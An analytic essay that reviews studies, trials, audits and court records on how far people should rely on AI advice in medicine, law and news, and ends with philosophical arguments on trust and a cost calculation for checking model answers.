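Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, which may have made radiologists feel that it covered every possibility. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the plain diagnosis.

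The step-by-step group may have done better than the plain-diagnosis group partly because its advice was right on one more case in 20. The group still did better when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. But when they looked only at cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, they found no significant effect of step-by-step reasoning.

Explanations can also improve a reliance score without helping people find errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. If a model is right 75% of the time, and explanations make people 4 points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, appropriate reliance rises by 0.75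 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points. The same explanations would lower appropriate reliance if the model were wrong more often than right.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment with a similar result, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. This fits Chanda and colleagues' finding if citations help people reject an answer that the source plainly doesn't support, but mislead them when the source appears to support it.

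### A copilot that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested advice that arrives while the doctor is still asking questions. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

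Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). The first-listed diagnosis was correct about 9 points more often with the assistant, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

The study also has an unusually good measure of over-reliance, because the assistant ran in the background even when physicians couldn't see it. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 17 percentage points of the 55.8%. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), though a study with 13 physicians could easily miss a real effect.

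The physicians without the assistant had no reference material, which makes the gain look larger than it would if they had been able to use a search engine. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

### Whether a team beats its better member

For a person and a model together to outperform the model, the person must correct more of its errors than they introduce. Suppose the model has accuracy a. If people end up right on a share r of the cases it gets wrong, and wrong on a share s of the cases it gets right, then:

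team accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

If the model is right 70% of the time and people correct half of its errors, they can wrongly override up to 21% of its right answers before the team becomes less accurate than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, they can wrongly override only 2.6%. As models improve, people need to be much more selective about overriding them.

The dermatologists weren't selective enough about when to follow CORA's advice. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The dermatologists' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They did far better with CORA than without it, but they would have scored about 5 percentage points higher by always accepting its answer.

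The best-known early result comes from Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory, and that the trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little. The same review describes a later trial in which 92 physicians made decisions about managing patients. Those who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

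The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Few of those experiments can have used a modern chatbot, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in a meta-analysis that updates automatically as new studies appear.

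AI advice can improve on people working alone by much more than it did in Goh and colleagues' trial. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The gap was widest on a case of a rare disease of the blood vessels, which was identified by 85.3% of the students with the model and none of those without. Students had a lot to gain on such cases, so the result is weak evidence of how much specialists would benefit.

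A person who performs worse than the model may still be useful. In most of these experiments, someone had already collected and written down the relevant facts, and Bean and colleagues' results show how much can go wrong at that stage. The comparisons also count errors without weighting them by severity, so a doctor who prevents a few disastrous errors but introduces a larger number of harmless ones would appear to make the results worse.

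### Warnings, confidence signals and other remedies

Of the remedies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, those that made people think harder worked best. Second opinions helped, as did "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Displays of the model's uncertainty had no clear effect, nor did explanations based on examples or on the features that influenced the model. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who may respond differently from professionals.

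Asking people for their own answer before showing them AI advice may also make the advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards. A hospital that delays the advice to prevent over-reliance could lose much of its benefit.

The review of organisation-backed advisors describes a 400-person test of a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. A disclaimer beside every answer gives people no reason to doubt wrong answers more than right ones, so they may reject more of both.

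A signal that varies from case to case could work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the Pakistani trial, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

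The physicians with the signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval includes gains too small to matter much. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the lights together, so we can't tell which helped. The trial also had no group with error-free advice, so we don't know how much of the harm from the errors the signals undid.

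Planted errors are also a favourable test for this method. The researchers inserted them by hand, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same errors. But Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. If the rating models shared a model's natural mistake, the light could well be green, and a physician who had learned to trust it would be less likely to look further.

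## Trials, audits and error records from everyday use

A few randomised trials have now followed real patients through visits that involved AI. Unlike experiments in which researchers choose the cases and score each answer against a key, these trials involve clinicians who may ignore the AI's advice and patients who may recover regardless of their care. Auditors have also checked products already on sale, and court decisions record hundreds of errors that nobody caught in time.

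### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior doctor to consult. AI Consult, a tool inside Penda's electronic records, checks the officers' work, but the officers still make every decision. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record to GPT-4o and shows a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red means a possible safety problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

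*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in June, reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The trial randomised officers rather than patients because officers who kept switching between the two conditions might have carried over what the tool had taught them. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

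Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly lower without the tool, but the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool (range 13 fewer to one more). The two results probably differ because the mix of clinics was different in each group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If Zimmerman patients were more likely to have a treatment failure for other reasons, the raw comparison would hide a benefit.

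The tool had a clearer effect on the officers' written work. Experts who didn't know which officers had the tool reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds that they agreed the diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But the experts judged the care from notes that the tool had helped to improve, so some of the gain may be in record-keeping rather than care.

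The evidence is mixed on whether the officers also treated patients differently. Antibiotic costs were 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost about 4 cents per patient to run. But Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, in malaria prescriptions or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but much less so about rare ones, because having no attributed cases among about 4,700 patients rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that care is as safe with the tool as without it.

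### Good advice that clinicians didn't take

The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

So under-reliance was the bigger problem here, as it was for the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. Experiments with planted errors are designed to find over-reliance, so someone who had read only those would have expected the opposite. Officers may sometimes have had a good reason to follow an alert only in part, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test, and a reviewer working from the notes might not see it. Even so, these patients would probably have benefited more if officers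 had acted on the advice they already had than if the model had been more accurate.

Penda had had this problem before. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version of the tool that officers had to open by clicking a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically. In early testing, that version gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but closing them all would have taken more time than the clinics had. Penda relaxed the threshold because clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them.

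### Why fewer errors need not mean fewer sick patients

Korom and colleagues, who include staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians reviewed records from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

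The study also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Given the 13% reduction, this implies that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 55% of visits. But treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial at the same network, so most of the errors the reviewers counted can't have led to treatment failure within two weeks. For instance, a missing follow-up plan counts as an error, but many of these patients had infections that clear up without one. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, makes the same point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

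The resulting benefit would be hard to detect. As a rough calculation, suppose treatment errors cause every failure and the tool prevents 13% of them. Failures would fall from 20 to 17.4 per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 85,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference if their results were independent, and it would need more in practice because patients who see the same clinician have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that put the number needed for modest effects on rare outcomes above 100,000. They analysed 9,347 patients in their trial, so it had little chance of detecting the improvement expected from the earlier study's results.

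The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large benefit but only weak evidence against a small one. Several features of the trial could also have hidden an effect. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned, and Penda already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve. Some benefits, such as those from treating high blood pressure, take longer than 14 days to appear, though the tool didn't lead officers to diagnose high blood pressure more often. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, but nobody has run this trial with one.

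### A chatbot that interviews patients first

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, gave AI the more limited job of interviewing patients before they saw a specialist. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. The chatbot, called PreA, interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes, then wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The analysis covers 2,069 patients at two hospitals, randomly assigned to use PreA on their own, with help from staff, or not at all.

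Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes after patients used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists spent a few more seconds reading the longer reports, so the net saving was about 65 seconds per patient. On a five-point scale, specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without. The comparison group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so a paper questionnaire might have achieved some of the same gain.

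Tao and colleagues also tested whether specialists simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions. An automatic classifier did little better than chance at telling notes that specialists wrote after reading a PreA report from notes they wrote without one. This is mildly reassuring, but few cases could have revealed a copied mistake, because the chatbot and the specialist reached compatible diagnoses in 66.7% of the cases that the researchers compared, and in most of the others the specialist had recorded nothing to compare. The main outcomes were time and ratings, so the trial can't show whether patients got the right diagnosis more often.

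The PreA study had much better results than the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public did no better with chatbots than without them. The two studies measured different things, but PreA's division of work may also have helped. PreA asked the questions, so patients didn't have to guess which symptoms mattered, and a specialist chose among the possible diagnoses.

### Notes written by AI scribes

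An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some of the consultations were recordings with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of two models then tried to refute each reported error. In 31.3% of the notes, the panel failed to refute at least one.

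Some of the errors would be hard for a later reader to spot. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. In one consultation, the clinician said they couldn't examine the patient, but the note had a physical examination section that described the rash.

The audit's most useful result is that its error rate depends heavily on the standard for accepting an error. When Fox and colleagues told the panel to refute an error wherever it defensibly could, it accepted 9.3% of a sample of candidate errors. With a more lenient instruction, the same models accepted 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The headline figure of 31.3% comes from the strict standard and may be too low. A physician who reviewed a sample of the panel's decisions upheld 20 of the 21 accepted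 errors, but also considered all nine rejected ones genuine. The figure could also be too high, because the scribes had no access to patient records. Excluding the invented names and dates that a record might have prevented lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues also cite a study with ties to a scribe vendor, in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. That rate and the figure of one note in three could describe equally accurate products, because if errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would contain at least one hallucination 36% of the time.

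Physicians' own notes contain errors too. In another vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. If that comparison is right, the scribe adds errors to about one note in nine, which is a real problem but a much smaller one than the first figure suggests.

Ontario's auditor general reported in May 2026 that AI scribes recommended by the province regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or hallucinated information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The tests used two simulated conversations, which is enough to show that a product has a fault but not how often it occurs.

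### Summaries of hospital records

Other tools summarise existing records. In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one called Epic IP Insights at a seven-hospital system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations.

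The "twelve percent" is therefore a share of statements, not summaries, and works out to about seven flagged statements per summary. If these were spread evenly, almost every summary would contain some.

The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the statements they checked, but those were only 295 statements from five summaries. If the same pattern held throughout, the true hallucination rate would be between about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, and about 15%, if every disagreement was a missed hallucination. Either rate is too high for a clinician to use the summaries without checking them.

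On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be unfair because long hospital records contain many old and repetitive notes. The tool's inconsistency is harder to excuse. When it summarised the same record twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time.

Comparisons with physicians have had more mixed results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness, though the physicians' summaries were somewhat more complete and the AI's more concise. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot with 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Junior doctors edited the AI's drafts less than physician-written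 ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts, so light editing doesn't prove that a draft was good.

Users' impressions of how much time AI saves them are a poor substitute for measurement. TechTarget describes a pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries in which nearly a third of clinicians thought they saved more than 15 minutes on each one. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and wasn't statistically significant. The pilot was small, and only ten physicians answered the survey.

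A product in use can also be weaker than the model its name suggests. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gives staff two general chat tools for work that may involve patient information. When the department's inspector general reviewed them, neither could search the web, so their knowledge was out of date. The department has since reported turning on search for one of them (VA OIG, 2026).

### Answers about the news

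The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC audited how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

Much of that figure comes from problems with sources. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 20% is the better guide for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is true, although bad attribution also makes the answer harder to check. Results also varied widely among the four assistants. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any of the others.

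Broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their journalism, and they may have judged attribution more strictly than an ordinary reader would. The audit also tested products from 2025, and tests of newer models suggest that these models would make fewer factual errors. But the audit used the assistants available to the public, with search, and many of their answers were still wrong on matters a reader could have looked up.

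### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts have since written more than 2,000 decisions about AI-fabricated material. The figure comes from the main public database, which Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

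The database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered".

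Some of the fall may be due to a delay in counting. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. But at the end of December 2025 the database held only an estimated 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must have found more than 200 older decisions since then, an increase of about a third. If the third-quarter figure eventually grew by the same proportion, it would reach 500, more than the current count for the first quarter. Charlotin now has automated help and may be finding cases sooner, so the decline may well be real, but it will take some months to be sure.

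Most cases involve people who represent themselves, but some involve professionals, including some who used specialised products. Entries from April 2026 name LexisNexis and CoCounsel, both sold for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal tools that search real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Courts have unusually good defences against false citations, because opposing lawyers have every reason to look for them and judges can look them up, but some false citations still get through. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in a May 2026 Georgia case as having relied on AI. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order, and the penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitration award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

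Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to prove, since anyone can search for a case and fail to find it. Many entries in the database involve real cases that a filing misquotes or misdescribes, and someone has to read the case to notice. If better tools eliminate invented cases first, the number of entries could fall faster than the number of misleading filings.

### A refunded consulting report

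In 2025 Deloitte's Australian branch delivered a report on welfare compliance to a government department for about A$440,000. A university researcher noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model, and refunded part of the fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

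The recommendations may have been sound even though the references were bad. But a client uses references to judge whether the analysis rests on evidence, and can't easily tell which parts the consultants worked out themselves. The errors were discovered because the report was public and a reader happened to know the field well. Most consulting reports are confidential, so we have little idea how many contain similar mistakes.

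### Errors counted without uses

A record of this kind counts errors but not uses. The number of recorded errors is roughly the number of uses, multiplied by the share that contain an uncorrected error, multiplied by the share of those errors that someone notices and records. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways the count in a court tracker could rise from 200 cases a year to 400.

| | Filings that used AI | Filed with an invented citation | Noticed and recorded | Cases in the tracker |
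| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100,000 | 1% | 20% | 200 |
| More use | 200,000 | 1% | 20% | 400 |
| More detection | 100,000 | 1% | 40% | 400 |
| Worse practice | 100,000 | 2% | 20% | 400 |
| Much more use, better tools | 400,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 400 |

In the last row, the tools have become twice as reliable while the number of cases has doubled. Someone looking only at the tracker couldn't tell this apart from lawyers becoming twice as careless.

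Use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If this year's fall in recorded cases is real, growing use makes it more encouraging, because it would mean fewer errors from more filings. But a survey of young lawyers at firms is weak evidence about people without a lawyer, who account for most of the cases.

The same gap makes it hard to compare groups. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), provisionally classifies 64% of 100 British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. The total also includes suspected and disputed cases.

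Medical incidents are even harder to count, because no judge documents them. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a London patient was invited to a diabetes screening in 2025 after an AI summary falsely recorded that he had diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary also included a made-up hospital address. This error came to light partly because a healthy man received a strange letter. The omission of a real diagnosis would be harder to notice, because it would not prompt a letter.

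Entries in an incident database can also differ greatly in scale, so their total has no clear meaning. The London case concerned one patient. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), a single entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers products approved for doctors across a province.

Checking a whole set of documents, or a random sample of them, avoids most of these problems. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported scanning all 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It confirmed about 100 invented references in about 50 papers, or roughly 1% of those accepted. GPTZero had a commercial reason to find them, and its software may have missed some. A false reference doesn't mean that a paper's results are wrong. But because the scan covered every accepted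 paper, repeating it each year with the same method would show whether the share is rising or falling. Courts could track false citations in legal filings by drawing a few thousand filings at random each year and looking up every citation.

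## When it is reasonable to rely on a model

A random sample of a model's answers can show how often it is wrong, but not how low that rate must be before people may act on its answers. Some philosophers think that a good enough track record justifies reliance. Others think that no track record is enough by itself, because a model that is nearly always right might still easily have been wrong.

### Pritchard's argument

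Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues against relying on the record. He grants that generative AI gives accurate answers with high probability. His argument has two main premises:

1. To know something, a person must have formed the belief in a way that could not easily have produced a false one. Philosophers call this condition safety.
2. Generative AI could easily produce a false answer, even on occasions when it produces a true one.

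It follows that a person doesn't know something if their only ground for believing it is an answer from generative AI. Pritchard thinks appropriate trust in any source also requires safety, so he concludes that generative AI is untrustworthy.

A lottery shows why Pritchard separates safety from probability. Someone who infers from the odds alone that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but he argues that they don't know it, because they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because its editors take care to print the right numbers. Newspapers surely misprint results more often than a given ticket wins the jackpot, so a lower error rate doesn't by itself make a source safe.

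To support the second premise, Pritchard points to hallucinations, which he thinks reveal "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. An expert who makes a mistake was still trying to be accurate. Generative AI usually produces true answers because it imitates experts, but it will also invent a source, then withdraw it as soon as a user objects.

### Whether safety matters for decisions

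Philosophers disagree about the first premise. In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2019) argues that safety serves no recognisable epistemic interest, and that we want instead to be able to get the right answers, whatever they turn out to be. In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus rejects three earlier counterexamples to the safety condition and offers a new one.

We can also explain Pritchard's examples by the decisions people have to make, without appealing to safety. He notes that you would be appalled if someone tore up your lottery ticket because of the odds. If a ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning $20 million, it is worth $2 on average. Looking up the result takes seconds, so tearing up the ticket is a bad decision whether or not the person knows that it lost.

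Pritchard also imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but comes close to failing every time. Nobody should jump with it, but the one in 100 chance of death is enough reason not to. He says skydivers carry a reserve to make the outcome safe. The reserve also makes failure much less likely. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently of the other, both fail once in 10,000.

I think safety matters in practice mainly because a fragile record may not last. A parachute that nearly fails every time may fail much more often in colder air. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected and healthy patients come from different collections, and the model partly learns to tell the collections apart, for instance by the space above the patient's shoulders.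 Because such cues have nothing to do with the disease, the model does very well in testing but worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

### Whether generative AI is unsafe

The second premise is too broad. Safety depends on the belief and how the person formed it, and generative AI is more fragile on some questions than on others. A current model will name the capital of France correctly however the question is worded, but its answer about an obscure court case may change with the wording. Lower error rates can therefore help answer Pritchard if they come from removing fragile answers. If a model declines to answer when it would be guessing, the answers it does give are safer as well as more often right.

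Indifference to truth doesn't make a source unsafe either. A thermometer is indifferent to truth, but people learn the temperature from it because its reading changes with the temperature. A source is unsafe if it could easily have been wrong. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen argues that this is often true of AI, because changes to an image that no human would notice can make an AI classifier mislabel it. He concludes that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge. That seems right, but it is a weaker conclusion than Pritchard's, and this kind of error could easily have happened only where someone might well have doctored the image.

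Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, turn the idea into a test of a single recommendation, for use when nobody can look up the right answer. Suppose a model recommends supplier A over supplier B. The procedure has four steps:

- Ask the same question several times.
- Change the wording or the order of the options without changing the decision.
- Make the situation more specific, for instance by adding that the company needs delivery within a week.
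- Move to a broader or related situation, such as a different industry.

A recommendation that changes in either of the first two steps has no warrant. One that changes only when the situation becomes more specific has conditional warrant, so the user should supply more detail before acting. One that remains unchanged even then has basic or strong warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the test on 40 questions for which experts had set the expected level of warrant in advance. For all six models, the average result never fell as the expected level rose, and for five of them the upward trend was statistically significant. On a separate set of 100 questions, people tended to agree more about recommendations that had stronger warrant. This is good evidence that the test measures how widely a recommendation holds, but a model that is consistently wrong about something would still pass every step.

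### Human testimony and checked answers

If we could gain knowledge only from infallible sources, we could learn very little from other people. Sánchez cites an estimate that 5% of outpatient diagnoses in the United States are wrong, affecting about 12 million adults a year. Most of us still think patients learn from their doctors what is wrong with them.

Pritchard would reply that doctors make a different kind of error. Vandenburgh compares a model that hallucinates to a person who tells you things they know 90% of the time and deliberately makes things up the other 10%. You shouldn't trust that person, and the model resembles them more than it resembles an honest doctor. But the main reason not to trust them is that you can't tell which statements they invented. If they only ever lied about fishing, you could believe them about everything else. So the comparison counts much less against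 a model whose errors stay within recognisable limits than against one whose errors could be anywhere.

Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its output or have independent support for it. The user needn't always do the checking. Newspaper readers don't verify lottery results, because the newspaper has already done so. Similarly, a product that shows only answers that have passed a good checker could be a safe source even if the model inside it is not. Pritchard's conclusion is therefore most convincing for unchecked answers from a model used on its own.

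### The case for a good enough record

The main opposing view is computational reliabilism. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as the view that a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. Nobody has to understand how the system works. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the philosopher Baron's related claim that sound inductive evidence can justify trusting AI systems that no one can explain.

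The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that one terrible error can discredit a system with an excellent record, as when face-recognition software identifies an innocent person as a criminal. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, answers that whether an error discredits the system depends on what caused it. An error that doesn't recur when someone runs the system again under the same conditions may be bad luck, but one that recurs probably comes from a systematic fault. When conditions change, as they did for face recognition when people started wearing masks, users should stop relying on the system until someone shows that it works in the new conditions.

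The advice about changed conditions applies well to language models, but the advice about repeating the run does not, because an answer that varies between runs is often a guess.

Durán also accepts that a high score isn't enough. Evidence of reliability includes how developers built the system and whether outside experts have scrutinised it. In one of his examples, drug-monitoring software flagged a patient as a likely drug abuser because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. The mistake would hardly have changed the average error rate, but a doctor who looked at her history could have found it. Reliabilists who ask for this kind of evidence would often give a user the same practical advice as Pritchard.

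### Trusting an agent and relying on an instrument

We rely on cars and clocks, but we trust people in a further sense. A tax adviser who cheats us has betrayed us, not just disappointed us as a car does when it doesn't start. Pritchard argues that a trustworthy informant must at least believe what they tell us. In an example he borrows from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they might feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. Pritchard thinks that generative AI has no beliefs, so it can't be a candidate for this kind of trust.

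Other philosophers emphasise responsibility. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that scientists can trust only agents who can take responsibility for what they do, so they can rely on AI but not trust it. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) raises the concern that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

This point doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs. A colleague who gives bad advice can explain themselves, apologise, lose their job or pay damages. A model can produce an apology, but it can't lose a job or pay damages, so a person or company has to bear the consequences of its bad advice.

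Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a more practical definition, in which reliance is the basic relation and trust is a matter of degree. The less you monitor something you appropriately rely on, the more you trust it. Users then have to decide how much monitoring is worth doing.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worthwhile if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

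p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that an answer is wrong, s the share of errors the check catches, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the cost of the check. Suppose an uncaught error costs 5,000, and a check costs 100 and catches 80% of errors.

| Model's accuracy | Expected loss with no check | Loss the check prevents | Net gain from checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 250 | 200 | +100 |
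| 97% | 150 | 120 | +20 |
| 98% | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| 99% | 50 | 40 | −60 |

Suppose checking an answer costs 100 and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs 5,000. The break-even error rate is then 100 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 2.5%. This means checking is worthwhile at 97% accuracy but not at 98%. If an error cost 500,000 instead, the break-even rate would be 0.025%, or one error in 4,000 answers.

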